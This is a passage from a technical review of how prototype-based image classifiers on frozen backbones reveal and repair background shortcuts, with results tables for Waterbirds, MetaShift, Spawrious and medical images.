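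Six computer-science students flagged prototypes in PIP-Net models for the Waterbirds and MetaShift datasets. Waterbirds combines birds with land or water backgrounds, and MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The researchers then compared several repairs. In the table, the worst group is the combination of class and background with the lowest accuracy. All figures are percentages.

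| Repair | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 71.9 | 80.9 | 52.4 |
| Removal | 92.6 | 74.4 | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 92.4 | 72.5 | 81.2 | 53.3 |
| ProtoPDebug | 92.5 | 71.6 | 80.9 | 52.4 |
| CBDebug | 93.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 |

Removing prototypes helped the worst groups slightly, and ordinary retraining undid more than half of the gain. These differences are small compared with the variation between sessions, but their direction is consistent with the shortcut returning. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3 between sessions. ProtoPDebug did not help, but its forgetting loss had to be adapted to PIP-Net, so the result may not apply to the ProtoPNets it was designed for.

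Removal alone lowered the named-concept classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8 to 13.9 percent. The researchers suggest that this model had too few other concepts to rely on, roughly 10 to 30 compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net. The drop supports Bontempelli and colleagues' warning about what remains after removal, though results varied widely between sessions.

CBDebug treats a flagged concept as illegitimate for every class, so a user can't forbid water for gulls but allow it for ducks. It also depends on prototypes that measure the shortcut well, because their activations determine the weights. Even after CBDebug's repair, PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy was 14 points below its average on Waterbirds and 25 points below on MetaShift.

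## What a head can reveal and repair when the backbone is frozen

After CBDebug's repair, PIP-Net still did much worse on some combinations of class and background than on average. The features underlying the prototypes may be one reason. Premise 5 is that changing or removing a prototype ends the model's reliance on the shortcut. With a frozen backbone, this can be true only if the features allow a head to separate the object from its surroundings.

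### Three ways to encode a bird and its background

Suppose a classifier has to tell gulls from woodpeckers, and its training photographs show gulls only over water and woodpeckers only over land. A frozen backbone might represent these photographs in any of three ways. For simplicity, each photograph gets a single vector with one or two entries.

| Photograph | Separate directions | One shared direction | Core feature missing |
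|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over water (in training) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Woodpecker over land (in training) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Gull over land | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Woodpecker over water | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

When gull and water have separate directions, a gull adds 1 to the first entry and water adds 1 to both. Neither entry identifies a gull by itself, but the first minus the second is 1 for both gulls and 0 for both woodpeckers. A head can therefore use this difference to identify gulls whether or not water is present.

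If the bird and the water share one direction, the backbone represents them only as a sum. A gull over land and a woodpecker over water both score 1, so no head can separate them, however many prototypes it has. Real mixtures are probably less even. If water added only 0.4, gulls would score 1.4 over water and 1 over land, while woodpeckers would score 0.4 over water and 0 over land. A threshold of 0.7 would still separate the two birds, with little room for error.

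If the core feature is missing, the backbone represents only the water. Removing the shortcut then leaves the head with nothing but a guess.

All three backbones allow perfect accuracy on the training photographs, so researchers need some gulls over land and woodpeckers over water to tell the backbones apart. They can train a simple classifier on the frozen features, using equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. If it separates the two birds well, the bird and the water lie in separate directions. If it fails, they can try again with land photographs only. The classifier can then separate the birds if the two features share a direction (feature values of 1 against 0), but not if the core feature is missing (0 against 0).

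Even when the directions are separate, ordinary training may not find the right one. A maximum-margin linear classifier fitted to the two training rows computes twice the first entry plus the second, and answers "gull" above 2.5. A gull over land gets 2 and a woodpecker over water gets 3, so it misclassifies both. A prototype projected onto the gull over water makes the same mistake, because its squared distance is 2 to the other gull and only 1 to the woodpecker over water. This is the wing-and-water problem again. A small trainable layer below the prototypes could learn to subtract the water first, but only if doing so lowers the training loss on some photographs.

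Deleting a prototype can even make a classifier depend on the background when it previously ignored it. A head could use the two entries directly as prototypes and subtract the water by counting it as evidence for woodpeckers. A person who sees patches of water counting towards "woodpecker" would probably delete that prototype. Only the first entry would remain, and it is 1 both for a gull over land and for a woodpecker over water, so the head could no longer tell them apart.

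PIP-Net's zero scores on the emergency hip X-rays don't show whether the backbone encodes a fracture feature, because a head trained on a strong shortcut may never have learned to use one.

### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) proposed a repair that also tests whether the features represent the class and the shortcut in separate directions. They train a network as usual, then refit only its last layer on a dataset with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and shortcut. If the refitted classifier correctly classifies gulls over land, the features must already have contained usable evidence about the bird.

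*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tests this repair on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50. The training set has 3,498 landbirds over land and 1,057 waterbirds over water, but only 184 landbirds over water and 56 waterbirds over land. After ordinary training, the network classified 74.9 percent of its worst group correctly. Refitting the last layer raised this to 90.7 percent and slightly raised overall accuracy, to 94.3 percent, so the features already contained most of the information the classifier needed.

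But when Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 exceptions from training, refitting made the model worse. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 33.4 percent after ordinary training to 15.1 percent after refitting. Without exceptions, the second dataset can't be balanced, so refitting rewards the shortcut just as the original training did. The backbone had also learned from a more one-sided dataset, which may have damaged its features, and these figures can't separate the two causes. But they do qualify the word "sufficient" in Kirichenko and colleagues' title, because the repair needs images that break the correlation.

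Results on other data are also less favourable. Spawrious is a collection of generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, with six combinations of training and test sets. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy in only one of the six combinations, from 34.5 to 45.2 percent, and lowered it in four. On a new set of generated vehicle pictures, where each training background again appeared with particular classes, worst-group accuracy was about 9 percent with or without refitting.

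Refitting a prototype head's class weights is also a weaker repair than refitting an ordinary last layer. An ordinary layer can use every entry of the feature vector, but the class weights can only recombine the activations of existing prototypes. If no prototype responds to the bird's bill, useful information about the bill may go unused in the backbone's features. Proto-RSet can partly overcome this limit by drawing new candidate prototypes from the same frozen backbone, but it needs a criterion for choosing the right ones.

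### How much damage the last layer does

The Waterbirds result gives one number for a whole network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each layer contributes in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They planted shortcuts in three datasets: a handwritten digit in the corner of small photographs of objects, the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and gender as a clue to hair colour in portraits. They started from ImageNet weights and divided each network into six blocks, with the final linear layer as the last block.

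They then trained two copies of a network side by side. Both copies saw the same images, one with the shortcut and one without. Some blocks were common to both copies and learned from only one version of the images, while the others adapted to them using the other version. This shows what happens when, for example, everything below the last layer learns from images with the shortcut and the last layer alone learns from clean ones. The share of the damage that a clean last layer undoes is

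recovered share = (E_s − E_m) / (E_s − E_c)

E_s, E_c and E_m are errors on clean test images. E_s is the error of a network trained entirely on images with the shortcut, E_c of one trained entirely on clean images, and E_m of the mixed network. The first three columns of figures below come from the Waterbirds experiment in which the background matched the label in nearly all training images. The last column is calculated from the formula. All figures are percentages.

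| Network | Error, clean training | Error, training with shortcut | Recovered share | Error with clean last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 67.0 | 7.4 |
| VGG-11 | 2.5 | 25.3 | 67.3 | 10.0 |
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 19.9 | 68.6 | 7.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8 | 10.9 | 79.8 | 2.8 |

Across the three datasets, a clean last layer undid about 67 to 88 percent of the damage. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this the last layer's share of "core feature forgetting", although the features were still there and the layer just did not use them. The rest is real damage below the last layer, mostly in the block just before it, and for ResNet-18 it leaves an error more than three times that of clean training. In practice, then, the three cases occur together, with most of the evidence about the bird still separable and some of it entangled with the background or lost.

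The reverse experiment, in which everything below the last layer learned from clean images and only the last layer was trained on images with the shortcut, is more surprising. As a share of the full gap, the error rose by at most 0.6 percent on Waterbirds and by 0.1 to 17.5 percent on the portraits. A head has little opportunity to learn the shortcut when its features have already adapted to clean images of the same task.

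Freezing a general-purpose backbone stops it from learning new shortcuts, but the head can still learn one from harmless features. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues trained only the final layers of their skin classifier, on top of frozen ImageNet features, and the classifier still came to rely on colour charts. ImageNet training had evidently produced features that respond to coloured patches, and the final layers could use them.

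Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that no single block encodes a shortcut alone. The planted digits were encoded mostly in the early and middle blocks, and gender mostly in the block before the final layer. So a head on an intermediate layer, like PixPNet's, may avoid some complex shortcuts but would still receive information about a watermark.

### Backgrounds in general-purpose features

Tsoy and Konstantinov fine-tuned their backbones on the task, so their results mix the effects of pretraining and task training. Testing a model that has never trained on the task can show the effects of pretraining alone. One such model is CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with class names written as text. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, CLIP correctly classified 60.0 percent of Waterbirds images overall and 31.5 percent in its worst group. SAM 3, a model that finds objects named in a text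 prompt, reached 64.1 and 38.0 percent. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reached 86.5 and 70.6 percent, but the researchers had told it to ignore the background, and its results dropped considerably without that instruction.

None of these models had been trained on the Waterbirds training images, so any link they made between waterbirds and water must have come from pretraining. But the scores don't prove that CLIP relied on the background. A model that favours one answer everywhere would also do badly on at least one group. The problem may also lie in the word "waterbird", which suggests water. If so, a head trained on CLIP's image features could still find good evidence about the bird.

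On Spawrious, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6 and 92.4 percent, often higher than that of networks trained on the task. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the pretraining data contain many dogs, and that breeds are not strongly associated with particular backgrounds. If they are right, a backbone can have a shortcut for some classes and not others, so a good result on dogs is weak evidence that the backbone will avoid shortcuts on X-rays.

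DINOv2's features evidently encode a photograph's setting in some detail. Pardyl and colleagues report that a linear classifier on these features identifies the type of scene in 55.4 percent of the photographs in Places365, which has 365 scene types.

Some of this information about the whole image also reaches the vectors of individual patches. *DINO-QPM* compares the average patch vector with the backbone's summary of the whole image, using a similarity score where 1 means the same direction. The score was 0.44 for the medium-sized DINOv2, 0.02 for a larger version and 0.09 for the older DINO. Classifying birds from the patches was 88.3, 86.5 and 37.1 percent accurate, respectively. The researchers suspect that the last two backbones lack global context in their patch vectors. This interpretation is tentative, and the few networks compared differ in other ways, but it suggests that a patch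 on the bird is useful partly because it contains information from elsewhere in the image. We can't tell from the similarity whether that information comes from the rest of the bird or from the water.

Information about the object can also end up in background patches. Transformers such as DINOv2 tend to store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own, such as plain sky. Newer versions have extra vectors called registers to hold this information. In *DINO-QPM*'s maps, 95.0 percent of the activation lay on the bird with registers, and 73.5 percent without them. A prototype that matches plain sky might therefore be responding to information about the bird that the backbone has stored there. In that case, deleting it as a background prototype would remove legitimate evidence.

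The most direct example for medical backbones comes from Sun and colleagues, whose pathology concepts included blur and tissue edges. Their frozen backbone encoded these artefacts before the classifier existed, so specialised pretraining does not guarantee that a backbone will be free of them.

### Prototype heads on DINO backbones

Several recent heads use a backbone from the DINO family that is kept frozen or nearly so. The comparison below lists three that use DINOv2, with the percentage of bird and car photographs each classified correctly, alongside a linear classifier on the same backbone.

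| Head | What is trained | Birds, head | Birds, linear | Cars, head | Cars, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoFM | projector, prototypes, class weights | 86.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| DINO-QPM | small network, class assignments | 88.3 | 87.9 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| DisParQ | concepts, attributes, decoder, then a linear classifier | 89.4 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 93.2 |

The papers train and evaluate the linear classifier differently, so its accuracy on the cars varies by up to five points even though the backbone is nearly the same. Only the two figures within a row are comparable. They show that a readable head on DINOv2 loses little accuracy compared with a linear classifier and sometimes gains some, since the trainable layers in ProtoFM and DINO-QPM can do more than a linear classifier. These layers can also combine frozen features into a new shortcut.

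ProtoFM, the model in *Tell me why*, has about 1.3 million trainable parameters. A projector maps each patch vector into a new space, where the head compares it with the prototypes. For each prototype, the head averages the highest few activations instead of taking the maximum, and the class weights can't be negative. One of the model's losses is similar to PIP-Net's alignment loss. Another keeps patches together if their features in the frozen backbone are similar. This second loss makes the prototypes more consistent, but if the backbone tends to group wings by the water around them, the prototypes would too.

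The bird model needs only 74 prototypes, about six per decision, so a person could inspect them all. *Tell me why* points out that many other models display three or four prototypes that together account for less than half of the score. On a synthetic bird dataset, ProtoViT used an average of 504 prototypes per decision. A user shown only three or four of them could easily miss a shortcut among the other 500. The proposed remedy is to print the share of the score that the displayed prototypes explain.

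The researchers also put ProtoFM on RAD-DINO, a backbone pretrained on chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.861, compared with 0.884 for a linear classifier. Hospital tags and scanner differences are well-known shortcuts in this task, but a small loss of AUC on images from the same dataset doesn't show whether either classifier relied on these shortcuts.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, compute prototypes by clustering instead of training them. Using a frozen DINO backbone, they filter out the background patches in each training image, then group the remaining patches of each class. The average of each group becomes a prototype. The groups must be roughly equal in size, so with five prototypes per class, each covers about a fifth of the remaining patches. This helps prevent all five from representing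 the same wing. However, a small watermark on a bird can't form its own group, and averaging would blend it into a prototype for feathers.

In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues keep the original backbone and the prototypes fixed, but insert new transformer blocks into the backbone and train them together with the class weights. The method compares favourably with earlier prototype models on birds, cars and dogs. However, the new blocks learn from whole images, including the backgrounds that the clustering left out. They could learn to move the features of a gull's wing closer to the wing's prototype whenever there is water nearby, without changing the prototype vector.

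DINO-QPM is presented as an alternative to prototypes and has none in the strict sense. A small network turns each patch vector into a set of features, and the head averages each feature over the image. An optimisation step then selects 50 features and assigns five to each class, all with equal weight. Each feature has a map of where it is active, so a person can inspect it much like a prototype. But averaging removes one protection against diffuse shortcuts, because weak activation across a whole stretch of water adds up, whereas a maximum would count only the strongest point.

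DisParQ goes furthest in separating the description of an image from its classification. It learns 1,024 part concepts without labels, chooses 16 for each image and assigns every location to exactly one of them. For each chosen concept, it stores an attribute, a code for how the part in this image differs from the concept's average. A decoder reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the image from the concepts, their locations and the attributes. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on the reconstruction is 83.2 percent accurate, compared with 83.4 percent on DINOv2 itself.

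Such a faithful copy should also preserve the backbone's shortcuts. On Places365, DisParQ's accuracy is within 0.1 points of DINOv2's, so it keeps information about the setting. Separate concepts probably capture some of this information, such as one for water, which a person could recognise. But the attribute of a wing concept could also encode that the wing was over water, since it describes everything about the region that differs from the average. Leaving out the attributes lowers accuracy by 12.2 points, so they contain much information that the concept names would not convey.

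Pardyl and colleagues can remove a concept from the description, run the decoder again and measure how much the class score falls. In their examples, the four most important concepts account for 56 to 100 percent of the total fall. Removing a concept this way would reveal reliance on a water concept, but not on water recorded in the wing's attribute. They leave using such removals to correct the classifier for future work.

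The way a head gets its labels can also introduce a shortcut. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* builds prototypes from frozen features of endoscopy images and gives every patch the label of the whole image. Healthy tissue in an image with a polyp therefore counts as abnormal, and the researchers warn that the abnormal prototypes may reflect the surroundings instead of the lesion. Their voting rule adds to the problem by calling an image abnormal only if at least half of its 196 patches look abnormal. A small polyp covers far fewer than 98 patches, so the classifier can find it only by also judging patches beside it to be abnormal. Self-attention may have carried information about the polyp into those patches, or they may show something else that tends to accompany polyps.

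### Coverage of the object

Some of these papers measure whether the evidence lies on the object. Zhu and colleagues propose a comprehensiveness score for how much of the object the prototypes cover. *DINO-QPM* uses a score called plausibility:

plausibility = activation on the bird / activation in the whole image

The activation is the sum of the maps that count towards the predicted class. DINO-QPM scored 95.0 percent, and the linear classifier on DINOv2 scored 42.6 percent. At first sight, this suggests that DINO-QPM has nearly stopped using the background.

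A comparison in the same paper shows why that doesn't follow. The researchers built a variant that classifies from DINOv2's summary of the whole image and uses the patch maps only for display. Its plausibility was still 99.2 percent, higher than the main model's. They rightly call the figure less meaningful for that variant. In the main model, the maps do add up to the class score, but each value on the bird comes from a vector that can depend on any part of the photograph. The plausibility score also enlarges the bird's outline by one patch, or 14 pixels, on every side, so a narrow strip of water counts as bird.

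DINO-QPM's training penalizes activation anywhere in the maps, and strengthening this penalty raised both plausibility and accuracy. The researchers think the penalty concentrates activation on relevant parts, but the model may instead be reading the same information from fewer patches. Either would produce a tidy map, and only changing the image background would distinguish them.

*Tell me why* tests its explanations on FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset with exact annotations of every part. One measure checks whether an explanation identifies the parts that distinguish two classes, and PIP-Net scored zero on it despite having very consistent prototypes. This measure provides stronger evidence than coverage, but it concerns core features, so a model could pass while also using a shortcut that every training image contained.

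### A test with a planted shortcut

The main experiments for ProtoFM, DINO-QPM and DisParQ don't plant a known shortcut to test whether the head reveals it. Bontempelli and colleagues came closer in their experiment with coloured squares, where they froze the pretrained layers of a VGG-16. After the correction, their model matched one trained without the squares, so the frozen features must have been separable enough for an object that distinct. But the researchers already knew what to forbid, and success with a square is weak evidence about shortcuts such as water or scanner noise.

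A fuller experiment could use cut-out birds and a frozen DINOv2. Researchers would place gulls over water and woodpeckers over land in nearly all training images, then train one head on these images and another on a balanced set. A second version would replace water with JPEG compression, which isn't confined to one part of the image. Before looking at any prototypes, researchers would train simple classifiers on features from the balanced set to determine which of the three cases applies. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the head or the backbone caused a failed repair.

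People who have received no warning would then inspect both heads and flag any prototype they consider illegitimate. The balanced head is necessary to count false alarms. Next, the researchers would swap the backgrounds of new images and record every prototype's change in activation, Δa. Because the class score is a weighted sum, they can calculate how much of its change passed through the flagged prototypes:

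revealed share = Σ over flagged prototypes (w · Δa) / Σ over all prototypes (w · Δa)

Suppose replacing water with land lowers a gull's score by 6 points, of which 2 come from flagged water prototypes and 4 from wing prototypes. The flagged prototypes then reveal one third of the drop. Setting their weights to zero would still leave a drop of 4 points, even with no water prototype remaining. If some contributions rise while others fall, researchers should report them separately, because they could cancel out in the total.

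After the removal, they would repeat the swap and measure accuracy on each combination of bird and background. They would then refit the head and measure again to see whether the shortcut returns. This design would test premises 3 to 5 on the same model, which matters because a prototype that people recognise may account for only a small part of the effect.

### Repairs outside the head

If the head can't remove a shortcut, or nobody can see it in the prototypes, the remaining option is to change the training images or the backbone. Roder and Schweighofer change the images with AutoBackSwap, a method that creates the missing combinations of object and background. They label the patches of a few hundred images as object or background and train a small detector on them. The detector cuts the object out of every training image, and a second network fills the hole. During training, each bird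 then appears on randomly chosen backgrounds from either class.

The Waterbirds experiment again uses a pretrained ResNet-50 and compares the method with several others. The method by Chang and colleagues also creates new images but requires an exact outline of every bird. GroupDRO prioritizes whichever group currently has the highest loss. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy in percent.

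| Repair | What people have to supply | With exceptions in training | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | class labels | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| GroupDRO | the background type of every image | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | a balanced set of images | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Chang and colleagues | exact outlines of all birds | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | rough patch labels for 287 images | above 92.7 | 92.2 |

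AutoBackSwap performs almost as well when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, because it creates its own. On the vehicle images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5 to 87.2 percent. On Spawrious, its advantage over Chang and colleagues' method was mostly small, and in one setting it did no better than ordinary training.

The method is more sensitive to how the bird patches are labelled than to how the backgrounds are filled. Filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two points. Accuracy drops sharply, however, if annotators mark only the patches that lie completely inside the bird. Including some extra background does little harm.

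Randomising a shortcut may also work better than erasing it. When Nauta, Walsh and colleagues painted over all the colour charts before retraining, their classifier still made many errors on images with pasted charts, perhaps because the retraining images contained no charts. AutoBackSwap pairs every kind of background with every class, so water still appears in the training images but no longer helps predict the class.

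A head on a frozen backbone could learn from swapped images to separate the bird from the water, if the features allow it. Roder and Schweighofer trained the backbone as well, so their results don't show how much swapping would help with a frozen one. Swapping would also take more computation. DINOv2's patch vectors depend on the whole image, so researchers would have to run the backbone on every new combination instead of computing the features once.

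Fine-tuning the backbone can help if it has lost or entangled the core feature, but only with suitable images. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, the same ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1 percent after fine-tuning on Waterbirds images with random backgrounds and 18.2 percent after fine-tuning on images with the shortcut. They also froze selected blocks or changed their learning rates. Their measurements of where a shortcut is located in the network partly predicted which changes would help, but which changes helped varied between datasets and networks, so there is no general rule about which layers to train. Fine-tuning can also make the prototypes harder to interpret even as accuracy rises, as Pardyl and colleagues showed in their comparison on PartImageNet.

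All of these repairs require someone to know roughly what the shortcut is. Background swapping requires the least detail, only that the shortcut lies outside the object. It could remove a hospital tag beside the lungs even if nobody had noticed the tag. It can't remove scanner noise or compression, because these are also in the pixels of the lungs and stay when the lungs are pasted onto a new background. For such shortcuts, researchers would need scans of both healthy and sick patients from the same scanner, or a way to imitate one scanner's noise on another's images.
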